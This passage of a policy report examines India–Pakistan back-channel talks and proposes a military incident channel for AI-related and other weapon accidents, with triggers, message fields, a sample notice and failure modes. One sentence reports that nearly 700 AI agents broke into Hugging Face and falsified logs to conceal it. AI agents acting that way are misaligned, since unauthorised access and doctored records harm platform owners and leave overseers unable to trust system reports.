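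The newspaper names three people on each side. The Indians were General M.M. Naravane, army chief from 2019 to 2022; Ram Madhav, a former general secretary of the governing BJP; and Ruchi Ghanashyam, a retired diplomat who once served in Islamabad. The Pakistanis were Sherry Rehman, a former ambassador to Washington whose party belongs to the ruling alliance; Isfandiyar Ali Khan Pataudi, a retired major general who had served in the main intelligence agency; and Sajjad Haider Khan, the foreign ministry's director general for South Asia and the only one of the six still in government service.

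They reportedly discussed terrorism, shared rivers, communication during crises and ways to prevent escalation. None of the press accounts mentions AI, and the six include no engineer and no air force or naval officer. Naravane's presence was still relevant because he led the Indian army, which runs the hotline, in March 2022, when an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and India apparently did not call.

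The meeting's stated aim is known only through press reports. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026), a report for The Express Tribune, quotes Sri Lankan media as saying that the meeting's main purpose was to strengthen crisis communication and that participants looked for ways to pass their ideas to Track 1. The Sri Lankan coverage may not be independent confirmation from the host country, because at least one account, Daily FT's *India, Pakistan hold backchannel talks in Colombo* (2026), took its information from an Indian broadcaster, WION.

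It is also unconfirmed whether any serving Indian official took part. Yousaf's unnamed sources said that foreign ministry officials from both countries attended, which would make it a Track 1.5 meeting. Indian government sources told NDTV (*Generals, Envoys, Lanka Hotel*) that no serving Indian was present and rejected the Track 1.5 label. The Indian version is better supported, because the three named Indians had all left office, while Yousaf withheld the names of the officials he said attended.

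Madhav disputes even the milder description. He told Business Today (*'Nothing official, they speak for themselves'*) that the event was the annual IISS dialogue, that no Track 2 meeting has so many countries, and that he spoke at one session and left. He may be describing the conference, while the other reports describe a smaller meeting on its margins. But if he didn't attend the smaller meeting, the published list of three Indian participants wrongly includes him.

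Neither government has confirmed that its officials took part. The statements in the table come from Arab News' *Pakistan foreign office official says unaware of reported ‘Track 1.5’ meeting*, ABP Live's *'No Official Participation'* (2026) and the Urdu newspaper Roznama Dunya (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Tahir Andrabi, spokesman for Pakistan's Foreign Office | Track 2 dialogue "is not meant to be public" |
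| 26 June | An unnamed official of Pakistan's Foreign Office | "No idea on anything other than Track 1" |
| 29 June | Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary | These are private events with no official participation, support or involvement, and India takes no cognizance of them |
| 2 July | Andrabi | He cannot comment, because the meetings were not Track 1. He is unaware that the director general took part, though the man was in Colombo for a mandatory training course |

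In his last answer, Andrabi placed the Pakistani diplomat in the city where the meeting was held, without admitting that he attended. The answer is also a reason to give little weight to official denials of knowledge about such contacts. In May, a Foreign Office spokesperson had said that Islamabad knew of no Track 2 or backdoor contacts, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan welcomes pro-dialogue voices in India as positive development*. A month earlier, Hindustan Times had reported at least four such meetings since the fighting of May 2025.

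The Colombo talks apparently produced no agreement or text. A person familiar with them told Hindustan Times that there was no significant outcome, and a Pakistani participant answered "No" when Arab News asked about a breakthrough. A day and a half of discussion was very unlikely to produce one. The more useful lesson is about publicity, since the public argument that followed was largely about who had attended and very little of it was about crisis communication.

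### Official, mixed or private talks

Any working arrangement eventually has to be settled in official (Track 1) talks, because only governments can order an officer to report an accident. India says it has no formal talks with Pakistan, which is true in the ordinary sense. But Hindustan Times reports that the DGMOs, serving officers who speak for their armies, still talk every Tuesday, so a narrow form of Track 1 has survived the freeze.

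The weakness of Track 1, or official, talks is that officials have little freedom to explore ideas. A Director General of Military Operations who wonders aloud whether his army might share the record of a faulty drone flight has, in effect, made an offer, which his superiors may then have to withdraw. Track 1 suits proposals that are already worked out, and no one has yet developed a joint proposal on AI-related incidents in enough detail for two armies to use.

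Private persons in **Track 2** talks can do that work while official talks are suspended, and they can drop a bad idea without embarrassing a government. The first known meeting after the fighting took place in London in July 2025, and IISS organised that one too. Rehman and Pataudi have attended many of the meetings since. The Indian participants have varied more, and have included sitting members of parliament, think-tank staff and at least one member of India's National Security Advisory Board.

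Such talks usually fail because nobody in government has to read the results. Misri said that participants speak for themselves and that the talks have little value for India. He had a political reason to play them down, but a retired diplomat who had attended earlier rounds gave Yousaf a similar assessment. The diplomat said that some Indian participants seemed inclined towards dialogue, but that the general view was that the Modi government was not ready for it.

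An organiser could reduce this problem by finding someone on each side, ideally an officer on the DGMO's staff, who agrees to read a two-page draft before the meeting. The organiser should also give participants something to write. At BASIC's Istanbul meeting in 2025, four participants wrote up their proposals under their own names, which gave officials something to reject or amend. There is no known equivalent from Colombo, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the Istanbul meeting took place before the fighting of May 2025.

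In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials can tell a private group immediately if a proposal would break a rule or offend a minister, which saves months of wasted drafting. They can also take good ideas back to their governments. However, news coverage may focus on the officials' presence, as it did after Colombo.

Mixed talks also work badly if only one government sends an official. If the Indian account of Colombo is right, the Indians heard from the Pakistani diplomat responsible for relations with India, while the Pakistanis heard only from people whom the Indian government could disown. Pakistan's foreign ministry has little reason to accept that arrangement again for a subject as sensitive as targeting software. Either both governments should send officials of similar rank or neither should send any.

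### The London workshop

A "Track 1.5" meeting on South Asia does not always include both Indians and Pakistanis. In October 2026 IISS hosted a Track 1.5 workshop in London on nuclear deterrence and strategic stability in South Asia, in partnership with the Islamabad think tank CISS. It was the eleventh in a series. The Arab News (2026) report names no Indian participant, and it is unconfirmed whether any attended. The workshop is evidence of contact between Pakistani specialists and a British institute, but without further proof it is not evidence of an India–Pakistan meeting. CISS describes the participants in the previous workshop, held in Islamabad, as senior policymakers, former diplomats, retired officers and scholars, and does not give their nationalities.

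The keynote speaker was Mazhar Jamil, a retired lieutenant general who advises Pakistan's National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons. He said Pakistan "offers to establish a robust crisis management mechanism" with India. He compared escalation in South Asia to an elevator rather than a ladder, meaning that the next crisis might skip the intermediate steps at which leaders could stop.

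Jamil offered the mechanism as a first step towards a political dialogue on all conflicts, including Kashmir. He also called for international mediation, accused India of moving towards a nuclear first-strike posture, and urged other countries to reconsider the waiver that lets India buy civilian nuclear technology. India would almost certainly reject that package, but it might find the mechanism easier to consider if Pakistan offered it alone, through the DGMOs, without mentioning Kashmir.

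The London series also gives a reason to expect only modest results from workshops. In comments that CISS published on a study of South Asia, the Pakistani analyst Naeem Salik wrote that a decade of these workshops had failed to remove most misperceptions, and he suggested changing the format to allow more dialogue. Salik was hardly a neutral judge, since he considered the study biased against Pakistan. But he was writing for CISS, which co-hosts the workshops, so his disappointment with them is harder to dismiss.

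### Soldiers or diplomats

Army officers should probably lead at first, because their weekly calls have survived the freeze. The two directors general of military operations (DGMOs) can also discuss a single stray aircraft without settling anything else. The Colombo meeting covered crisis communication, terrorism and the Indus waters in a day and a half. If diplomats negotiate all of these together, an agreement on stray drones may have to wait until they resolve the water dispute.

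One weakness of a military lead is that the DGMOs are army officers, so they may not know the answer to a question about an air force battery. The armies could easily fix this by having an air force officer sit in on the call.

The other weakness is legal, because either army can stop an agreed practice at any time. Diplomats negotiated the existing agreements on airspace, missile tests and nuclear accidents, and only diplomats can extend or amend those agreements. They are also better at noticing that a phrase such as "loss of control" might amount to an admission of liability. Starting with the diplomats would be slower and more visible, but each foreign ministry should still see the draft early, even if its diplomats never meet their counterparts.

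### Meeting alone or beside a larger event

A conference gives people a reason to travel and a truthful explanation if a journalist finds them. Madhav could say he had come to speak at a session, and Misri could describe the events as private and organised by private parties. A bilateral meeting in a hotel without a conference would be much harder to explain.

The conference gave the talks little cover, though. The Express Tribune reported the Colombo meeting the same week, and Misri was answering questions about it by 29 June. A large event also attracts other governments. S. Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, attended a dinner for conference participants that included some of the Indian and Pakistani delegates. Hindustan Times does not report that he joined the separate discussions, but even a dinner can suggest the American mediation that India resists. Organisers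 of a technical meeting on air-defence mistakes would do better to choose a low-profile conference, perhaps on aviation safety, that no senior American is likely to attend.

United Nations meetings offer a different sort of political cover, since Indian and Pakistani officials attend them anyway and can speak about military AI without addressing each other. But dozens of other states are also in the room. A UN body can agree on general principles, but it will not decide which officer in Rawalpindi answers a call about a drone. Pakistan would also be tempted to criticise India in front of the other states, and India to reply. Wording from UN meetings would be useful in a bilateral text, but the two countries would do better to negotiate that text elsewhere.

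### What the two governments have said about military AI

India and Pakistan disagree most clearly over law. In her commentary for APLN, Sahar Khan describes Pakistan as one of the more vocal supporters of legally binding limits on lethal autonomous weapons. Pakistan argues that unconstrained autonomy is destabilising, particularly between long-standing rivals. India prefers responsible use under existing humanitarian law and resists categorical bans to keep its technological options open. Each position suits the country that holds it, because a ban would restrain India, the richer state, more than Pakistan, while flexible norms would leave India free to use its larger research budget.

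India has nonetheless become more active on the subject. On 21 October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a BJP member of parliament, spoke for India in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. She said India had developed a domestic framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI in defence, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). She also said India had co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June. India was therefore supporting multilateral discussion of military AI in the same month it disowned the private meeting with Pakistanis in Colombo.

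Sujan Chinoy, who heads MP-IDSA, a New Delhi think tank that the defence ministry funds, made a similar argument at a defence forum in Beijing in September. He said that AI was shortening the time for decisions and creating vulnerabilities that urgently required global norms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). Jamil's concern in London was also speed, though he was talking about crises in general and wanted a bilateral mechanism. Neither man was announcing government policy, but an Indian and a Pakistani with good official connections have each argued publicly that a future conflict may move too fast.

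| Issue | Pakistan | India | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on autonomous weapons | Wants binding limits | Resists categorical bans and prefers non-binding norms | They differ |
| Human control over weapons | Says meaningful human control must be preserved | Says human judgement and oversight are essential | They agree in general terms, but might define them differently |
| Nuclear launch decisions by machines | Has not signalled support | Has not signalled support | They agree, though neither has promised the other anything |
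| A bilateral crisis mechanism | An adviser to its nuclear command has offered one | Refuses formal talks but keeps the DGMO hotline open | They differ on dialogue, while both use the existing line |

The disagreement about binding law need not prevent a first agreement. A practice of reporting accidents would be non-binding, as India prefers, and would leave Pakistan free to keep arguing for a treaty in Geneva. Pakistan might refuse even this modest bilateral practice because accepting it would seem to concede that voluntary measures are enough. A sentence stating that the practice does not affect either side's position in multilateral negotiations should address that concern.

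India's evaluation framework could also help start a discussion. Sehrawat said its principles include reliability, safety and transparency. A Pakistani expert could ask, for example, how an army tests whether a system is reliable in bad weather, without asking which systems India has or where it keeps them. Indian participants could ask the same of Pakistan.

### From the easiest item to the hardest

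The items below are ordered by how much each requires a government to disclose, admit or give up. The first official conversation should start with the third, because private specialists can handle the first without official permission and the second does not require a meeting. A Pakistani commander would also have learned nothing useful from either of those two in March 2022.

1. **The meaning of human control.** Specialists can take one imaginary case, such as a battery that fires unless its operator objects, and ask whether each side would call that human control. Nobody has to reveal a secret. This is easiest because a private group can simply publish its answers, and neither government has to adopt them.

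2. **Separate statements on nuclear launch.** Khan proposes that both states publicly reaffirm that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has shown any wish to do otherwise, so the statements would cost little. They come second because officials would have to approve the wording, and one government may wait for the other to go first.

3. **Prompt notice of stray drones and missiles.** The DGMOs already discuss some of these events, and Khan suggests a dedicated mechanism for drones that cross the border. The subject needs no definition of AI, since a drone that has crossed the border is dangerous whether its software or its engine failed. But the side at fault has to report its own failure, which India apparently did not do in 2022.

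4. **A pause before automated air defences widen their targets.** Khan proposes that each military require a second confirmation before an automated system expands its set of targets during an ambiguous alert. Each could adopt the rule alone. It is harder than giving notice because a pause may let a real attack through, and an opponent who knows about the rule could send ambiguous targets on purpose.

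5. **Gaps in missile-test notices.** In London, Jamil complained that India does not give advance notice of tests of submarine-launched missiles. This would be a useful item because an unannounced launch can confuse both people and software. The 2005 agreement already covers these tests, so Pakistan could ask for compliance rather than a new promise. But India would then have to discuss the most secret part of its nuclear force.

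6. **Records of what happened.** After an accident, each side would want to know what data the other's system used and who approved the action. Keeping such records at home is fairly easy. Showing them to an opponent could reveal how a weapon chooses its targets, and India never took up Pakistan's request for a joint investigation of the 2022 accident.

7. **Restraint in cyber operations near nuclear command systems.** Khan recommends an informal understanding that neither side will attack infrastructure connected with nuclear command. Both have an interest in it, because a leader who suspects that warning data are false may act in haste. However, each side would have to hint at which networks it considers connected, which is valuable information for a spy. Neither could easily tell whether the other was complying.

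8. **Limits on autonomous weapons.** This comes last because the governments disagree about the principle as well as the details, and because India also arms against China. Pakistan can continue to press for such limits at the UN, and putting them on a first bilateral agenda would probably end the meeting early.

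## Designing the incident channel

A workable incident channel could be a written-message line beside the existing DGMO hotline, with duty officers at both ends day and night. India and Pakistan have no such line. An officer would use it whenever their side lost control of a weapon or hit something by mistake, whether or not they suspected a software fault. The triggers, message fields and deadlines below are this report's suggestions for a drafter, except where they are attributed to a named person or organisation.

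### What counts as an incident

The definition of an AI-related incident requires only that an AI-supported system "may have" gone wrong, because an officer who has just lost a drone will rarely know why.

A definition of an incident that covered only malfunctions would be too narrow. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes accidents, in which an AI system malfunctions, from inadvertent escalation, in which leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and worsen a situation. Suppose targeting software correctly matches a radio signal to an old record of a command post, and an officer approves a strike on the building, which has since become a clinic. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the other side still needs to know that the clinic was not the intended target.

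The United States and China agreed to an incident channel without publishing a definition of an incident. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The next day China's State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

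When the United States and China met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system that left out chip export controls. The idea was about three years old by then, and the two governments announced their agreement within a week. The narrow agenda may not explain the agreement, since both governments had also become more alarmed about new AI models. Still, India and Pakistan would be wise to keep Kashmir and the Indus waters out of any talks on a channel.

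The US–China channel shows that rivals can agree to set up an incident channel, but so far it provides no evidence of how well one works. On 10 November Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week later that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No public report up to 20 November describes a working channel.

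The new US–China AI safety channel may not be a military one, since ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists faster work on military crisis communications as a separate item. A closer match for India and Pakistan is the dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents proposed by Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai. The proposal came out of Track 2 talks, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

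### Should the event or its cause trigger a call?

Analysts of the US–China channel mostly expect it to be used for incidents caused by AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Using the channel only for incidents caused by AI would keep the number of messages low and, over time, give both sides a record of how AI systems fail.

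For a military line between India and Pakistan, the event is a better trigger for a call than its cause. A drone may drift across the Line of Control because of a broken radio, a jammed satellite signal, a mistaken instruction or faulty software, and its operator may be unable to tell which. If the duty to call covered only AI failures, the officer would have to investigate first, and could easily decide that the rule did not apply. Such a rule would not have covered the 2022 missile accident, which no investigator has blamed on AI.

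Software can also hide the cause of an incident. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, and tried to conceal their actions by falsifying logs. An officer who waited for a system's own records before calling might wait a long time and then report something false.

A cause-based trigger would also make the caller admit that the weapon uses AI and that the AI failed. This would be of little immediate use to the recipient, because a stray missile is just as dangerous if it was launched because a technician left a cable attached.

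The main objection to an event-based trigger is that it would cover too much, since small drones regularly cross the Line of Control. Drafters can deal with this by leaving small unarmed drones to local commanders. Another objection is that the trigger would miss AI failures that produce no visible event, such as a wrong target that an officer notices and rejects. The channel does not need to cover these, because its purpose is to prevent misunderstandings and the other side can't misread something it never sees.

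A side would have to call if it knew or suspected that:

- one of its missiles, armed drones or loitering munitions had crossed the border or the Line of Control without an order, or was out of control and heading there;
- its air defences had fired at a civil aircraft, or at a military aircraft that was inside the other side's airspace in peacetime;
- one of its strikes had mistakenly hit a nuclear site, a base with dual-capable systems, or a place full of civilians;
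- its software had entered the other side's military networks or critical infrastructure without orders, or had done more there than its orders allowed.

Officers are least likely to follow the cyber rule, because reporting that a program went beyond its instructions may mean admitting that a spy agency deployed it. Negotiators could drop that rule without weakening the others.

Either side should also have the right to ask about something it can't explain. The side that sees a stray missile on radar may know about it before the duty officer on the side that launched it. If investigators later found that an AI-supported system had played a part, the side responsible would have to answer extra questions about the system.

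### Who calls whom

Two published proposals differ on whether India and Pakistan need a new hotline. Sahar Khan, in her APLN commentary, calls for a dedicated drone channel for rapid clarification, de-escalation and working out who launched a drone. She argues that traditional hotlines rely on people establishing responsibility at human speed, while future incidents may involve swarms, false radar tracks or misplaced confidence generated by AI. The South Asian Voices commentary on AI targeting instead proposes rapid clarification over the existing military hotlines, along with an understanding between the two states about which types of target are especially sensitive.

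Khan is right that the existing line may be too slow, but a drone line would not cover missiles or mistaken air-defence shots. It might also sit idle for months, and Sethi warns that states lose time in a crisis looking for the right channel unless they have regularly used and tested one. The DGMOs already speak every Tuesday, so it is probably better to put a text terminal in the same rooms as their telephones and test it during each call.

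The terminal needs staff at all hours. Each army would have to authorise a small group of duty officers, perhaps colonels, and seat an air force officer with them. Each naval headquarters should have a direct link to the room.

The duty officer must be able to send the first message without asking permission. They would inform the DGMO at the same time but not wait for an answer, which might take hours if the DGMO had to consult a minister. Some generals will dislike letting a colonel speak to the enemy for the whole country, but the colonel would only fill in a form whose wording both governments had approved in peacetime. Officers will sometimes send a mistaken notice, for example about a drone that turns out to belong to someone else, and can correct it in the next message.

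Two links within each country matter as much as the line between them. Drone units, missile crews and air-defence batteries need standing orders to tell the duty officer within about a minute if they lose control of a drone or missile. The receiving duty officer needs a direct line to air-defence control. Otherwise a clear message could reach Rawalpindi or New Delhi but not the battery commander in time, leaving the commander to guess what is approaching.

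### What the first message must say

The first message should answer only the questions that affect the recipient's next decision:

| Field | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| Message number, code and time in UTC | Indian clocks run 30 minutes ahead of Pakistani ones, so local times could confuse two events |
| Number and type of weapons | To match the message with the radar picture |
| Position, course, speed and height | To warn people, clear civil aircraft and try an interception |
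| Type of warhead | To judge the worst case, especially with a dual-capable missile |
| Whether anyone ordered the event | To judge intent |
| Whether other weapons are out of control, and what the sender has stopped | To judge whether more are coming |
| What the sender does not know | To avoid treating a guess as a fact |
| Time of the next message | To know how long to wait before drawing conclusions |

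The form has no space for the cause, the name of any software or an apology. Ministers can apologise later if they choose. Khan also proposes a protocol for explaining which systems were engaged, what was spoofed and what was misidentified. Nobody could answer those questions reliably in five minutes, so they are better left to the following days.

Every field should allow "unknown" as an answer. An officer who is not allowed to write it will either delay the message or guess, and a wrong guess about the warhead could ruin the sender's credibility for the rest of the crisis.

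### One incident, minute by minute

Suppose State A loses control of an armed drone, which flies across the border into State B. State A could be India or Pakistan, and the timings would be the same. The table compares the drone with a missile that strays across the same border. The figures for the two weapons' movements come from simple arithmetic. The officers' times are optimistic guesses, which the two armies could replace with measured times after a few drills.

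| Minutes after crossing | Drone at 180 km/h | Missile at about 1 km/s | What the officers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crosses the border | Crosses the border | State A's crew realises it has lost control, and State B's radar detects the object |
| 2 | 6 km inside State B | Hits the ground 120 km inside State B | State A's crew tells its duty officer |
| 4 | 12 km inside | – | State A's duty officer opens the line |
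| 5 | 15 km inside | – | State B's duty officer answers, and the two exchange codes |
| 6 | 18 km inside | – | State A sends the message and reads it aloud |
| 7 | 21 km inside | – | State B's air-defence commander receives it |
| 10 | Hits the ground 30 km inside State B | – | State B's commanders compare the message with their radar picture |
| 30 | – | – | State A sends a second message |

If the drone crossed at 16:00 UTC, the first message might read:

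> This is message 1, sent at 16:06 UTC. One of our armed drones crossed the border at 16:00. We have lost control of it. At 16:05 it was 15 km inside your territory, flying directly away from the border at 180 km/h and a height of 900 metres. It carries one small conventional warhead. We did not order it to cross or to attack. We know of no other weapon out of control, and we have stopped launches of this type in the sector. We do not know the cause. We will not object if you shoot it down. Our next message will reach you by 16:30 UTC. This notice is not an admission of fault.

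A call can rarely prevent the impact, and almost never when the weapon is a missile. In the missile case, the message reaches State B's air-defence commander five minutes after the impact. A faster telephone would not get it there in time, because the missile lands before State A's duty officer has opened the line. In the drone case, State B gets about three minutes' warning, which might be enough to shoot the drone down or move people indoors.

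The call is more useful for helping State B decide how to respond. State B's commanders already know that a weapon from State A has exploded near one of their bases, and they must consider whether a larger attack is beginning. From the call, they also learn that State A denies ordering the attack, says nothing else is coming and has promised another message at 16:30. State A may be lying, but State B's own radar can show whether more weapons are coming. If it detects none, the commanders lose fairly little by waiting another twenty minutes before retaliating.

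Khan's pause-and-verify rule would help during the first few minutes by requiring a second confirmation before automated air defences widen the range of targets they fire at. State B's battery could still fire at the drone but would be less likely to fire at an airliner behind it, even if State A never called.

### The following hours and days

State A should send its second message on time even if it has learned nothing new, because a missed deadline would look like a change of plan. It could then report every hour until both duty officers agreed that the danger was over. A possible timetable for the rest is:

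- **Within six hours:** The foreign ministries confirm the facts in writing, and State A explains how to handle the wreckage safely.
- **Within 24 hours:** The two DGMOs talk, and each orders the units involved to preserve their records, ideally as sealed logs.
- **Within three days:** State A gives a provisional account that answers Khan's questions about engagement, spoofing and misidentification.
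- **Within 30 days:** State A reports its findings, including whether an AI-supported system played a part, or explains the delay and sets a new date.

The 1991 airspace agreement already requires a prompt investigation of an inadvertent violation and a report "without delay". A timetable would mainly add specific deadlines to these requirements. Thirty days may be too short to investigate a software fault, so the provisional account matters more than the final one.

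For the longer term, the best model is the Incidents at Sea agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It set rules for their warships and aircraft, such as a ban on simulated attacks on the other side's ships. The two navies exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and their representatives met every year to review how the agreement was working.

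The yearly meeting is probably the part most worth copying. After the collision of September 2026, India and Pakistan mainly traded accusations. Officers who expected to meet again in March would have some reason to save an argument until then. The comparison has limits, because both crews can usually see what happened in a collision, but only one side may be able to see why software made an error.

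### When leaders should take over

Officers can deal with most stray drones themselves. The South Asian Voices commentary proposes that political leaders communicate immediately when an incident leaves intent unclear. Taken literally, this would bring prime ministers into nearly every case. A narrower rule would refer an incident to them only if the weapon was dual-capable, hit a nuclear site or a dual-capable base, or brought down an airliner, or if the recipient's commanders had asked for permission to retaliate. The analyst Melanie Sisson likewise argues in VOA that communication on the US–China channel should reach the two leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

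The leaders of India and Pakistan also need a way to talk. In *Why a hotline is needed to help bring India and Pakistan back*, published on 7 May 2025, the day India struck Pakistan, Jaffrey and Wheeler (2025) call for a trusted, confidential line between them. They recall that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev exchanged letters in which each acknowledged that both countries were vulnerable to nuclear war. They also cite the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who saw the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963 as the best example of rivals becoming more confident that both would hold back.

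The 1963 hotline carried typed text rather than voices, which gave each side a written record and time to translate. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. An incident channel would carry similar messages, explaining military movements that the other side might otherwise misread.

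India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their prime ministers since 1989, so they already have the equipment that Jaffrey and Wheeler want, but they lack the trust to use it. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached an understanding without a hotline, which suggests that willingness to communicate matters more than the equipment.

Akhtar writes that Pakistan might first use the DGMO hotline to deal with firing along the Line of Control. As the crisis grew, it might try the foreign ministries' hotline while also contacting Beijing and perhaps Washington. If the two armies attack across the international border, she expects both hotlines to fall out of use. Pakistan's army and intelligence chiefs would then talk to India's national security adviser and the US defense secretary.

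The DGMOs agreed to stop the fighting of May 2025, but an incident channel should not depend on them alone. Each prime minister could name one trusted official, such as a national security adviser, with a terminal on the same text network. These officials could talk privately when a publicised call between prime ministers would be politically impossible. Akhtar also raises the possibility of a formal crisis mechanism that would include the United States, China and neutral parties. India insists on bilateral dealings, so this is unlikely, and it would be too slow for the first hour of an incident.

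### CATALINK, a line of last resort

Text terminals in headquarters would be of little use if bombs or cyberattacks had knocked out the networks between them. CATALINK is a proposed communication system for that situation. It would connect heads of state and senior nuclear commanders and supplement existing hotlines rather than replace them. Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security's *Last Chance* (2020) explains how it would work:

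1. In peacetime, representatives of the two governments meet and exchange secret encryption keys in person.
2. In a crisis, a user switches on a small, very simple computer called a Puck. The user proves their identity, for example with a password and a physical security key, and types a short message.
3. The Puck encrypts the message and passes it to a relay network called ROCCS, which is always on. ROCCS sends it by whichever route still works, such as satellite, fibre-optic cable or radio.
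4. The recipient's Puck decrypts the message, and only then does the sender get a receipt.

A message would take about ten minutes, even if the recipient were ready. If an officer in the invented incident started typing at minute 4, the message would arrive at minute 14, after even the slow drone had landed. Prewritten and pretranslated messages could greatly reduce this delay. Indian and Pakistani officers can both work in English, so translation should delay them less than it would most rivals.

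The design is also meant to let each government trust that neither a rival nor an American company has tampered with its machine. Anyone can inspect the hardware and software designs. Each government could have its own processor made at a factory it trusted, and choose its own encryption method. This seems particularly suitable for India and Pakistan, which would be unlikely to accept each other's equipment.

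*Last Chance* considers a regional conflict, such as one between India and Pakistan, in which local networks are badly damaged but networks elsewhere work normally. In the worst version, leaders also distrust the people who control the official lines. CATALINK might help in that case, but it would not help if a leader had a working line and refused to use it.

CATALINK is also not a working system. In December 2025 its developer still called it a blueprint but said the technology was viable (Institute for Security and Technology, *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights “CATALINK”*, 2025). India and Pakistan could copy its best features now, including text messages, keys exchanged in person, receipts and prewritten wording.

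| Arrangement | Who communicates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DGMO hotline | Indian and Pakistani armies | Operating |
| Prime ministers' hotline | Indian and Pakistani leaders | Set up in 1989, with little known use since 1999 |
| US–Soviet hotline of 1963 | American and Soviet leaders | Went into operation, and leaders used it |
| Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 | American and Soviet navies | Took effect, with yearly reviews |
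| US–China AI incident channel | No users named | Agreed in September 2026, with no public report of operation by 20 November |
| Military AI hotline | American and Chinese militaries | Proposal by Jiang |
| Drone line | Indian and Pakistani militaries | Proposal by Khan |
| Rapid clarification over existing hotlines | Indian and Pakistani militaries | Proposal in South Asian Voices |
| CATALINK | Leaders and nuclear commanders | Blueprint |

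### When the channel fails

**Nobody answers.** The duty officer should send the text while the telephone is still ringing, so that it is waiting when someone arrives. A receipt would show whether anyone had opened it. After two minutes, the officer could try the foreign secretaries' line and the other side's High Commission. After ten, the matter should go to the officials whom the prime ministers have named. The rules should state that an unanswered call must not be treated as a signal, since the other duty officer may be dealing with a power cut. Besides the Tuesday test, the armies should test the line at random hours, because a call at three in the morning is probably the most likely to go unanswered.

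**A caller fakes an officer's voice.** The Institute for Security and Technology now lists AI-generated deepfakes among the dangers to older hotlines. Officers should never treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. They could require a matching text message from a terminal whose keys the two sides had exchanged in person, and a code from a card that changes daily. If the text terminal failed, the recipient would hang up and call back on a known line. These checks would take perhaps a minute, which would matter little in the missile case because the missile has already landed. They would confirm only that the message came from the right office, and an authorised officer could still lie.

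A government might attack deliberately and report a malfunction. No form can prevent this, but the recipient can check several fields in the report. It can compare the reported course and speed with radar data, and watch for the next half hour to test the claim that nothing else is coming. A yearly review would also expose repeated excuses, because three "lost" drones over air bases in one year would look like a pattern. A single well-prepared lie at the start of a war would be much harder to catch.

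**A message leaks.** Triolo told VOA that the survival of the US–China channel would depend on how it protected sensitive information. The same is surely true of a channel between India and Pakistan. The two sides could promise not to publish messages or pass them to other countries, but drafters should assume that someone will break this promise and write the form so that a leaked message would do little harm. The sample message, for example, reveals nothing important about State A's software. Both governments should also be free to say publicly that their officers are in contact, so that neither has to deny a call that is already publicly known.

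**The line is overloaded.** *Last Chance* includes a warning from Paul Davis of RAND, an American research organisation, that demand for communication may rise dramatically in a crisis and overwhelm the system. Text needs little capacity, so the duty officers would probably be overwhelmed before the equipment. Two officers can't discuss forty drones one at a time, so they should send one message for each event rather than each object, and mark the most urgent messages.

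The list of triggers would have to shrink in open war, because few commanders would report a stray drone while both sides were launching drones deliberately. The wartime list could cover missiles launched without orders, shots at civil aircraft and accidental strikes on nuclear sites. Everything else could wait for the next call between the DGMOs.

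## Agreeing on data provenance

India and Pakistan could start work on data provenance without meeting, because each army can recheck its own target records in private. Agreement becomes much harder once one army has to show the other where a bad record came from. The most thoroughly reported recent error of this kind is an American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. Old data almost certainly contributed to it, but AI's role is less clear.

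### How an old record becomes a target

Military information goes out of date at different speeds. A mobile missile launcher may leave its position within an hour of a satellite photographing it, while a headquarters may stay in one building for thirty years before a school takes over the site.

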